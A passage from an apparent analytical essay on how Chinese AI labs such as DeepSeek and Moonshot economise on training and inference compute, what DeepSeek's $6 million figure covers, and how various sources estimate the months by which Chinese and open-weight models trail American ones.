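| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | Not in the launch post | 6.2 × 10²³ per trillion tokens |

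Kimi (2026), Moonshot's model team, doesn't give the number of training tokens in its launch post for K3. If K3 was trained on as many tokens as K2, its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as V4-Pro's. If it was trained on as many as V4-Pro, its pre-training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even the higher figure is less than a twentieth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Luong lists for Grok 4, a model from a year earlier.

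The first formula leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a model compares each token with earlier ones, and attention takes more work as the input gets longer. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the K2 report, mentions that doubling K2's attention heads, the parallel units that make these comparisons, would add 83% to the compute for each token at an input length of 128,000 tokens. The heads must therefore account for roughly 83% of the work at that length, so the formula counts only about a sixth of it. The error in training estimates is much smaller, because developers do most pre-training on shorter passages. DeepSeek extended V3's inputs to 128,000 tokens in a separate stage that took 4% of the total chip-hours.

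A pre-training estimate also leaves out post-training. This hardly matters for V3, whose post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million GPU hours, but newer models get far more. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes how Moonshot trained nine specialised versions of K3 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its scores, and then merged them into one. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated environments where the model could work, for training and testing. Sandboxes can't easily be converted into FLOP, so the table's figures for 2026 models are best read as lower limits on the total.

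### Savings in training

A developer can lower a training run's FLOP count by activating fewer parameters or using fewer tokens. Faster arithmetic and busier chips don't change the FLOP count, but they reduce the chip-hours needed to reach it, so comparing runs in FLOP misses savings that a comparison in chip-hours would include. Better architecture and data can also produce a more capable model from the same FLOP.

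The mixture-of-experts design reduces the number of active parameters. Each layer has many small networks, called experts, in place of one large one, and a router sends each token to the few experts that score highest for it. V3 uses eight of these per token, plus any shared experts that process every token. It therefore activates only 5.5% of its parameters for each token, while V4-Pro activates 3% and K3 a little under 4%.

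A dense model with the same total size as V3, using all its parameters for every token, would need 18 times as much compute to train on the same text. But it would also be better, so the saving at equal quality is smaller. One commenter on *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, a LessWrong post, estimates that activating one parameter in 30 has about the same effect as multiplying compute by six. The estimate is informal, but unlike the factor of 18, it compares models of equal quality.

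The design works well only if the experts share the load. If the router keeps choosing the same few, the chips that hold the others sit idle. The usual remedy is a penalty for uneven loads, which makes the model slightly worse if it is too strong. For V3, DeepSeek relied mainly on a different method. It gave each expert i a bias bᵢ, and the router picks the experts with the highest values of

sᵢ + bᵢ,

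where sᵢ is the expert's score for the token. After each training step, the bias goes down by a small fixed amount for overloaded experts and up for underused ones. It affects only which experts run, and not how much their answers count. K3 runs 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and Moonshot calculates the biases directly from the distribution of scores, which adjusts them faster than DeepSeek's fixed steps.

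Using 8-bit numbers raises peak speed, but they cover a narrow range of values, so one unusually large number can force the others scaled with it towards zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups so that a large number affects only its own group. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up long series of 8-bit products. In one test this caused errors of nearly 2%, so DeepSeek moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It kept the most sensitive operations, including attention, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) differed from that of 16-bit training by less than 0.25%.

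Those trials show that 8-bit training did little harm, but they don't measure how much time it saved. The doubling of speed is theoretical. V3's chips did useful work at 35% of their 16-bit peak, a rate a well-run cluster can also reach with 16-bit numbers. The faster arithmetic probably made up for the difficulty of training a sparse model over slow links, rather than making DeepSeek's chips more productive than other companies'.

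Slow links between chips reduce utilisation. In a mixture-of-experts model, data about each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back again. On V3's cluster, this took about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, lets the chips compute on one batch while another batch's data is in transit. DeepSeek reports that this can hide all the communication, which would make training up to twice as fast as doing the two in turn. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, because the links between servers carried 50 gigabytes per second, compared with 160 for those inside a server. Each chip had to use 20 of its processing units for handling traffic instead of arithmetic.

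DualPipe also reduces another kind of waiting. DeepSeek split V3's layers into 16 stages on different chips, and later stages have nothing to do until earlier ones finish. With p stages, a common schedule called 1F1B wastes

(p − 1)(F + B),

where F is the time for a forward pass and B for a backward pass. DualPipe wastes

(p/2 − 1)(FB + B − 3W),

where FB is the time for a forward and a backward pass that overlap, and W is the part of the backward pass that works out the changes to the weights. Suppose F is 1 unit, B is 2, W is 1 and FB is 3. With 16 stages, the waste falls from 45 units to 14. An earlier schedule, ZB1P, already brings it down to 15 on the same assumptions, so most of DualPipe's advantage probably lies in hiding communication. DualPipe requires each chip to store two copies of its share of the model, but V3's experts were spread over so many chips that this took little extra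 memory.

The Muon optimiser reduces the number of tokens needed for training. An optimiser is the rule that turns measured errors into parameter changes. Muon updates each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out the size of the change in different directions, which helps the model learn from rare patterns in the data. If it reaches the same loss with 10% fewer tokens, training takes 10% fewer FLOP. *Kimi K2* describes Muon as token-efficient in its abstract but gives no figure there.

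In very large models, training with Muon can become unstable because some attention scores grow out of control. Moonshot's version, MuonClip, limits these scores, and K2 trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss. After a bad jump, a developer may have to go back to an earlier copy of the model and repeat the work, so avoiding one saves compute that doesn't appear in either formula. DeepSeek, which also avoided having to go back during V3's training, adopted Muon for V4.

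Other changes aim to get a better model out of the same FLOP. V3 learned to predict more than one future token at each position, which gives it more to learn from the same text. For V4, DeepSeek adopted an architecture called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which its researchers had published in January 2026. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to a running total that the next layer reads. Hyper-connections replace the total with several parallel streams and mix them at every layer:

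Xₗ₊₁ = BₗXₗ + CₗF(AₗXₗ).

Here Xₗ holds the streams before layer l, F is the layer itself, and the matrices A, B and C control what the layer reads, how the streams mix and where the output goes. B acts again at every layer, so if it enlarged the signal by 10% each time, the signal would be about 300 times too large after 60 layers. DeepSeek prevents this by requiring every entry of B to be zero or positive and every row and column to add up to 1. Its software reaches such a matrix by rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times.

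This removes an obstacle to larger models, but V4's results don't show how much compute it saved, because DeepSeek changed the attention, the optimiser and the data at the same time. DeepSeek also worked on giving models a separate memory for stored knowledge, but *DeepSeek-V4* does not list such a memory among the model's main innovations.

The techniques overlap, so multiplying their claimed savings would greatly overstate the total. Comparing whole models is safer. Moonshot, which developed K2 and K3, estimates that K3's architecture, data and training methods together are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, so K3's methods would need about 40% of the compute to reach the same result. K3 came out a year after K2, so this is roughly one year's gain.

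In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4-Flash (the model before post-training) beat that of V3.2, an updated V3, on most benchmarks. V4-Flash has about a third of V3's active parameters but was trained on more than twice as many tokens, so its pre-training took only about a quarter less compute than V3's. The saving is larger when people use the model, because each token takes about a third of the computation that V3 needs.

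A later model cut active parameters further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists 8 or 16 billion active parameters and reports results on par with V4-Pro, which has 49 billion. The developers also credit better selection of training data, so the model's design doesn't explain all of the improvement. The results again come from internal tests of base models.

GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, saves compute in reinforcement learning. A common older method trains a second network, often as large as the model, to predict how well the model should do on each task, and then rewards answers that beat the prediction. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the group's average:

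advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 point while the rest earn 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Right answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6, so training shifts the model towards the right ones.

The possible saving follows from the first formula. For N active parameters, producing each token takes 2N FLOP and learning from it takes 6N. Training a second network of the same size would add another 6N. Dropping that network therefore saves up to about 43% of the arithmetic (6N of 14N), along with the memory needed to hold it. This couldn't have made V3 noticeably cheaper, because all of V3's post-training took about 0.2% of its chip-hours. It matters more for reasoning models such as R1, and for V4, where DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate specialists in areas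 such as mathematics and programming.

### Savings in running the model

Much of the recent Chinese work on efficiency reduces the cost of running a model, especially on long inputs. As a model processes and generates text, it stores information about every earlier token in a cache to avoid recomputing it. The cache grows with the input and can fill the chips' memory, which limits how many users a server can handle at once.

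DeepSeek's V3 caches a short summary of each token instead of the full set of numbers for every attention head, and reconstructs those numbers when needed. V4 also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. Some of its layers then attend only to the merged entries that seem most relevant, while others merge many more tokens into each entry and attend to all the entries. With a million tokens of input, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's compute per new token and 10% of its cache, despite having more active parameters. V4-Flash needs 10% of the compute and 7% of the cache. The saving is much smaller for short inputs, where attention accounts for little of the compute.

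Moonshot took a different route with K3. Of the model's 93 attention layers, 69 keep a memory of fixed size that they update as they read, and only 24 store something for every token. Each of these 24 stores 512 numbers of two bytes, so a million tokens take up

24 × 512 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 25 gigabytes.

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), an independent analysis, gets the same result from K3's published configuration. It puts K3's cache at about a thirteenth the size of the cache of Llama-3.1-70B, a dense Meta model with far fewer total parameters. K3's cache would be nearly four times as large if all 93 layers stored 512 numbers per token. This agrees with *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, which reports a saving of up to 75% for Kimi Linear, the smaller model in which Moonshot first tried the method. Kimi Linear also produced output up to six times as fast at a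 million tokens.

Some of these savings reduce quality. Moonshot gave K2 half as many attention heads as V3 because matching V3 would have increased compute on long inputs by 83%, but this made K2's loss 0.5% to 1.2% higher. Moonshot and DeepSeek also store most of their newest models' parameters as 4-bit numbers. This saves memory, but DeepSeek notes that on today's chips V4's arithmetic runs no faster than it would with 8-bit numbers.

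Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it. A small model trained on much more text can match a larger one. V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, V4-Pro on about 670 and V4-Flash on nearly 2,500. DeepSeek could probably have trained equally good models with less compute by making them larger, but each answer would have cost more. Low active parameter counts are therefore partly a choice to make models cheap to use, not just a sign of too little training compute.

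Reducing the compute needed to run a model also helps with reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate many long answers to learn from. But it does almost nothing for pre-training, where a lab with few chips is at the greatest disadvantage. V4-Pro's 27% figure is for running the model, and DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to pre-train it as it did for V3.

### What the $6 million paid for

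The claim that DeepSeek built a leading model for $6 million comes from a table in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek added up the chip-hours for pre-training, for extending the length of inputs and for post-training, and multiplied them by an assumed rental price:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million.

The figure is believable for what it covers. Processing 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters would take about 1.8 million H800-hours at 50% utilisation and 3.7 million at 25%. At the same price of $2 per H800-hour, pre-training would cost between $3.7 million and $7.4 million. Assuming V3's utilisation, the same calculation gives about 7.8 million H800-hours, or $16 million, for V4-Pro.

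The figure excludes the earlier research, as DeepSeek said. It also excludes R1's reinforcement learning, because it covers only V3, although R1 made the number famous. V3 gained some of its reasoning ability by training on the outputs of an earlier R1-series model, and the cost of producing that model is presumably missing too. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. At the $40,000 per installed chip assumed earlier, the 2,048 H800s alone would have cost $82 million.

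The AI Futures Project cites an estimate of $1.6 billion for the real cost behind R1. That figure makes sense only as the cost of hardware that a company uses for years, on experiments, failed attempts, several models and serving users, not as the cost of a single training run. At $2 per chip-hour, $1.6 billion would pay for V3's training 287 times. Spent on hardware, it could have bought 40,000 chips, about 20 times as many as V3's run used.

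Both amounts can be roughly right. Repeating V3's final run would cost about $6 million for someone who already knew exactly what to do and could rent the chips. Building a company that can find out what to do costs closer to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. DeepSeek looks impossibly efficient if the first figure is taken as its research budget, and wasteful if the second is taken as the price of a model. Neither figure is directly comparable with an American lab's yearly spending, which also covers serving customers.

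Comparing final runs with research budgets requires both figures for the same period. Denain and Wu matched the reported spending of MiniMax and Zhipu with the models each company released about three months later, because most of the research on a model comes before its release. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP each run used. The same method would work for DeepSeek if it published its yearly compute spending.

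### R1 against o1

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The claim that DeepSeek matched OpenAI with a tenth of the compute is usually based on these estimates.

R1's figure is fairly solid, because V3's pre-training accounts for 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of it and the rest is a reasonable allowance for later stages. The figure for o1 is a guess that assumes OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model. If the o1 figure is off by a factor of three, the ratio could be as low as about three or as high as 30.

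The comparison also leaves out the experiments behind each model, including those OpenAI needed to discover that reasoning models worked. DeepSeek could already see that they did. Epoch claims only that R1 was close behind o1 on some benchmarks, and it considers many claims about R1's low cost exaggerated. The ratio is therefore weak evidence about how efficient the two companies were overall, though it suggests that DeepSeek could produce a competitive reasoning model with several times less training compute.

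### The limit on model size

According to Zhang, Liang puts the largest models at 800 billion active parameters, which nobody outside the American labs can verify. The available informal estimates are of the same order of magnitude. The LessWrong commenter puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 650 billion active parameters and Mythos 5 at 1.3 trillion, which fits Anthropic's prices if the company keeps about 80% of its revenue after serving costs. But before Moonshot's figure of 104 billion active parameters for K3 was known, the same commenter guessed about 65 billion, even though K3's total size was already public. Guesses about models whose total size is secret could easily be further off.

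Tests of factual recall don't settle the question either. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's total parameters from how many obscure facts it can recall. Its estimates for four versions of Kimi K2, each with a trillion parameters, ranged from 682 billion to 1.4 trillion. The total also doesn't determine the number of active parameters. A model with 3 trillion parameters would have 90 billion active if it used 3% of them and 600 billion if it used 20%.

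The Chinese figures are public. When Liang spoke in May 2026, they matched his description of tens of billions, with 49 billion active parameters in V4-Pro and 32 billion in K2. K3 exceeded that range two months later. If the 800 billion figure is right, the largest American models had about 16 times as many active parameters as V4-Pro and nearly eight times as many as K3.

Suppose DeepSeek trained a model with 800 billion active parameters on V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens. That would take

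6 × (8 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

or 16 times as much as V4-Pro. At V3's utilisation, 20,000 H100s would need almost nine months, during which DeepSeek could do nothing else with them. The 50,000 GB300 chips that Liang mentioned would need about six weeks if each counts as 2.53 H100s, so his number of chips is reasonable for a run of this kind.

The estimate depends heavily on the number of training tokens. If DeepSeek kept V4-Pro's ratio of tokens to active parameters, the larger model would also need 16 times as many tokens, and compute would rise about 270-fold. The run would then take 20,000 H100s about 12 years. American labs may train their largest models on far fewer tokens per parameter, so a tenfold gap in active parameters could mean a tenfold to hundredfold gap in training compute.

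Chinese developers have responded to the limit in different ways. Moonshot tripled the number of active parameters between K2 and K3, arguing that open models will fall further behind if developers improve only what comes after pre-training. The larger model requires more chips to train and serve, and Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers soon after K3's launch because it lacked the compute to serve them. DeepSeek instead cut active parameters from 49 billion in V4-Pro to at most 16 billion in V4.1-Flash.

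## Measuring how far behind the models are

A capability lag is the time between when a leading lab reaches a level of capability and when a follower reaches it. To measure it, an analyst chooses a level, finds the first American model and the first Chinese (or open-weight) model to reach it, and subtracts the dates. Averaging these lags over many levels gives the kind of figure newspapers quote.

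### A worked case

The levels usually come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimates how hard each benchmark is, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

In the scores that Epoch AI published for models up to December 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a level of 144 on 25 March 2025, with a score of 144.03. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached that level on 25 July, with 145.26, so the lag at this level was four months.

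An analyst can also start from the follower's model. In the formula that yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies to open-weight models,

lag = D − T,

where D is the date of the follower's model and T is the earliest date on which a leader's model scored at least as high. For Qwen3, T is 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 at 146.76, so the lag is 100 days, or 3.3 months. This is slightly too short, because o3 was better than Qwen3, while counting from Gemini 2.5 Pro is slightly too long. The independent newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, reports both ends of such a bracket. He also fits a trend line to each country's best models and measures the time between the lines, which evens out the accidents of release dates but hides sudden changes.

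The lag at a single score level is a poor guide to the overall lag. Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 all came out between September and December 2025, and all scored below o3, which had been out for seven and a half months when V3.2 was released. Raising the level by less than three points therefore increases the lag from four months to more than seven, and the Chinese models had still not reached the higher level. An average that leaves out levels they have not yet reached will understate the lag.

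The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Qwen3 is 141.9 to 148.4. At the top of that range, Qwen3 would have beaten Grok 4, which xAI had released two weeks earlier. Averaging reduces this kind of error. Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

A gap in scores does not show how long the follower needs to catch up. The Next Web (2026) reports Stanford University's finding that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, with 1,503 points against 1,464 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the leader's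 answer about 56% of the time.

Even on one index, the lag in months and the gap in points can give different impressions. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, between January and May 2026. Epoch compares those 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. When a leading model makes a large jump, the gap in points widens at once, but the lag grows only as time passes without a trailing model matching it.

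### The estimates compared

Two government bodies have tested Chinese models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, then published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model that Zhipu had released in June. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers both models but only their hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the newest measurement, from October 2026.

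| Source | Lag | Follower | Test | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months (4 to 14) | Chinese models | ECI | 2023 to 2025 |
| Epoch AI | 4 months | Open-weight models | ECI | January to May 2026 |
| CAISI | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | April 2026 |
| Liang | 12 to 18 months | DeepSeek | His own judgement | May 2026 |
| CAISI | About 6 months, 4 in hacking | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks in four fields | June 2026 |
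| UK AISI | 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Hacking | July 2026 |
| scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Kimi K3 | His own estimate of its ECI | July 2026 |
| Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | October 2026 |

The figures for GLM-5.2's lag in months are based on the release dates of the models CAISI found comparable to it, which were GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. CAISI did not give the lag in months itself.

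The seven-month and four-month averages cover different groups of models over different periods, so they don't show that the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's results for open-weight models alone have barely changed. In October 2025, it put their lag at three months and about 7 points. UK AISI did find that the gap in hacking had narrowed, down from a range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but it warns that open-weight models may not repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

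A figure of "up to nine months" that circulated in late November comes from the headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). It is a projection of how far Chinese models may fall behind, so it doesn't belong in the table.

### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of benchmarks alone can change the estimated lag fourfold. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

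CAISI combines its benchmarks much as Epoch does. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results and converts abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

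Most of this difference comes from a few tests. On three public mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%, but these tests are so easy that they barely distinguish strong models. On PortBench, a secret test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the mostly secret version of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46%, 63% and 79% respectively.

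Secret tests matter because a developer can train a model for the questions it expects, either deliberately or by accidentally including them in the training data. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern as V4 Pro. Zhipu placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard programming tests, but it scored 42% on PortBench when CAISI tested it, well below Opus 4.6. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared separate sets of public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two.

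Tuning probably isn't the whole explanation, though. One of the largest gaps CAISI found was on a public set of hard, multi-step hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 solved 71% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%. UK AISI also found a longer lag on long tasks. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on 70 short hacking tasks, but in a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

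Faulty testing can make the lag look too long. People who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies so that the Chinese developers don't see the questions, and some hosts run the models badly. This is little concern for CAISI's test of V4 Pro, because CAISI ran the model on chips it rented itself and first reproduced DeepSeek's result on one public benchmark. The prompt can also affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Zhipu had supplied, and that difference was larger than the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on those tests.

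Estimates of the lag vary most for Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end programming. scaling01 calculates a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, but programming and work with software tools make up 58% of that index. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks had no hacking tests and little serious mathematics, and Epoch's early results put K3 behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. From the results then available, scaling01 estimated an ECI of 155.5, which gives the lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months in the table. His range for the score is 153.9 to 158.2, which could change the lag by months.

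Hacking tests also showed K3 well behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months, but K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a browser component, K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so about 20 times. K3 may be almost level with the leaders at building web pages but half a year or more behind them at other tasks.

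All these estimates use release dates, and a lab may have a model long before it releases it. If the leader holds a model back for h₁ months and the follower for h₂, then

true lag = public lag + h₁ − h₂.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until almost four months later. Counting from the announcement raises Qwen3's lag from 3.3 months to 7.1, though the version OpenAI released may have been better than the one it announced. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company launched it for selected customers. American labs probably hold models back longer than Chinese ones do, partly because they do more safety testing, so the true lag is probably at least a month longer than the public one. Nobody outside the companies knows h₁ or h₂ for most models.

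Liang may also have been estimating something different. Every measured lag in the table is the time since the leaders were at the follower's present level, but an investor may care more about how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level. For Mythos Preview, scaling01's trend lines give 11 months, with a range of about 9 to 14, which overlaps with Liang's 12 to 18. For released models in 2026, though, four to eight months is better supported than his figure as an estimate of the lag the table measures.

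### Turning months into compute

To compare a lag with a compute gap, we need to know how fast the leaders' effective compute grows. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Suppose that the training compute of leading models grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x. The 3x means that a result which took 10²⁶ FLOP last year takes 3.3 × 10²⁵ this year. Effective compute then grows by

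g = 5 × 3 = 15

times a year. If a follower has 1/R of the leader's effective compute and both grow at this rate, it reaches the leader's current level after L months, where

g^(L/12) = R, or L = 12 × ln R ÷ ln g.

A lag of seven months therefore corresponds to a compute gap of 15^(7/12), or about 5x. A 10x gap corresponds to a lag of about 10 months, and a 20x gap to about 13 months. Liang's two numbers, a twentieth of the compute and a lag of 12 to 18 months, are consistent under this formula.

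The growth rates are the weakest inputs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute rose from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in July 2025, which is closer to 4x a year than 5x. With g = 12, a 10x gap would mean a lag of 11 months.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure, because nobody retrains last year's models with this year's methods at full scale. A common estimate is about 3x a year, close to the 2.5x that Moonshot claims between K2 and K3. Epoch AI also has a higher estimate of 6x a year, with a wide range. At 6x, g is 30, and the lag falls to 8 months for a 10x gap and 11 months for a 20x gap.

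Some gains come with little extra training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 139.35 on the ECI in April 2025, and the thinking version scored 145.26 three months later. Epoch estimates that both used 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. The estimates probably leave out some extra post-training, but better methods and data must account for much of a gain that large.

The formula assumes that the compute ratio stays constant. Suppose the gap is 10x today, and American compute grows 5x a year but Chinese compute grows only 3x. In a year the gap will be 16.7x, and the backward-looking lag will have grown from 10 months to more than 12. The forward-looking lag, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, is already almost 13 months today, because the follower's effective compute grows only 9x a year. The two lags are equal only when both sides grow at the same rate.

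It also assumes that both sides have the same methods at the same time. This assumption can fail badly, as it did for DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok 3. Epoch estimates that Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 88 times as much as R1. With g = 15, R1 should have come out about 20 months after Grok 3. Instead, R1 came out four weeks before Grok 3 and scored slightly higher. R1 was a reasoning model, and its training method was probably worth far more than an ordinary year's progress. The formula gives some information about averages over many models, but very little about any particular pair.

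The difference in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant, because progress can speed up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A seven-month lag since then covers as much progress as a lag of about 13 months did before.

### Why catching up is faster

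Measured lags are shorter than these calculations predict. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports a lag of six and a half months and an American advantage of roughly 16x in computing power. With g = 15, a 16x gap should produce a lag of 12 months, and with g = 30, almost 10. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a similar calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It found that a 16x advantage in training compute would mean a lead of about 13 months if Chinese labs did not train on American models' outputs, and that training on them closes about half of that lead. A 13-month lead implies that g is about 13, close to the 15 used here.

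A faster rate of efficiency gains may explain the difference. The 3x and 6x estimates describe progress in general, but the compute needed to match a level that some model has already reached falls by an estimated 16x to 60x a year. At 16x, a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later, and at 60x it would take less than 2 × 10²⁴.

Catching up is faster partly because the follower knows that the goal is reachable and roughly how the leader reached it, so it can skip many failed experiments. It can also learn from the leader's outputs. The first model to reach a level is often larger than necessary because its developer was trying to get as far as possible, while a follower can aim for that level with a smaller model trained on more text. The catch-up rate is also based on whichever developer's model reaches a level with the least compute, so it reflects every new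 record but none of the failures.

If the follower's compute grows 5x a year and the compute needed for a fixed level falls 16x to 60x, its effective compute for reaching that level grows 80x to 300x. The same formula then gives much shorter lags, in months:

| Compute gap | g = 15 | g = 30 | g = 80 | g = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 10x | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 20x | 13 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
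| 100x | 20 | 16 | 13 | 10 |

Catch-up rates convert compute gaps of 10x to 20x into lags of five to eight months, almost exactly what the tests show for 2026. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because American labs rarely publish their training compute, so estimates of the catch-up rate rely heavily on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. The rate may therefore largely reflect the same short lag it seems to explain. It will also be too high if followers tune their models to public benchmarks. The rate already includes whatever followers gain by training on leaders' outputs, so subtracting that gain separately, as the Institute for Progress's calculation does, would count it twice.

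DeepSeek's lag is harder to explain. OpenAI probably had 50 to 190 times its compute in May 2026, which would mean a lag of 14 to 23 months with g between 15 and 30, or 8 to 14 months at catch-up rates. CAISI measured a lag of about eight months. With g between 15 and 30, that corresponds to a compute gap of only 6x to 10x, so V4 Pro performed as if DeepSeek had 5 to 30 times the compute it really had. Part of this apparent advantage may not be real, because OpenAI divides its compute among more uses and had better models than it had released.

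## Judging whether invention and copying make up for less compute

Chinese models trail by fewer months than their developers' compute would predict, and the usual explanation is that scarcity has made those developers more efficient. But efficiency alone doesn't narrow a gap. A better method helps a smaller lab catch up only if it helps that lab more than it helps the larger one. Epoch AI applied this test in April 2026 to judge whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete with them. In terms of effective compute,

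new gap = old gap × leader's gain ÷ follower's gain.

If a new optimiser makes training three times as efficient for everyone, a 10x gap is still 10x. If the follower's training becomes 6x as efficient and the leader's 2x, the gap falls to 3.3x. If the leader's efficiency improves more than the follower's, the gap grows, even though the follower's models are improving.

Epoch considers three things a follower can do: invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only invention could put the follower ahead of the leaders, though a follower that has caught up by copying needs a smaller invention to pass them.

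### Inventing better methods

Scarcity changes what researchers look for. Export controls left DeepSeek with slow links between chips, which gave it a strong reason to find ways to work around the delays. A small lab can also take more risks. A failed run the size of V4-Pro's would waste about $16 million of chip time, while one 16 times as large would waste more than $250 million, so the larger lab has more reason to stick to methods it trusts. Zhipu provided a recent example of invention under scarcity in November 2026, when it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, because its planned model with roughly 3 trillion was late, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, but this claim concerns size, not training compute.

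History offers some support too. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that research doesn't need the largest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was trained on two GPUs. Google's researchers developed the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, on 8 to 64 GPUs. Sutskever estimates that 64 GPUs from 2017 equal about two current ones. If so, DeepSeek's 20,000 chips could run 10,000 experiments of that size at once.

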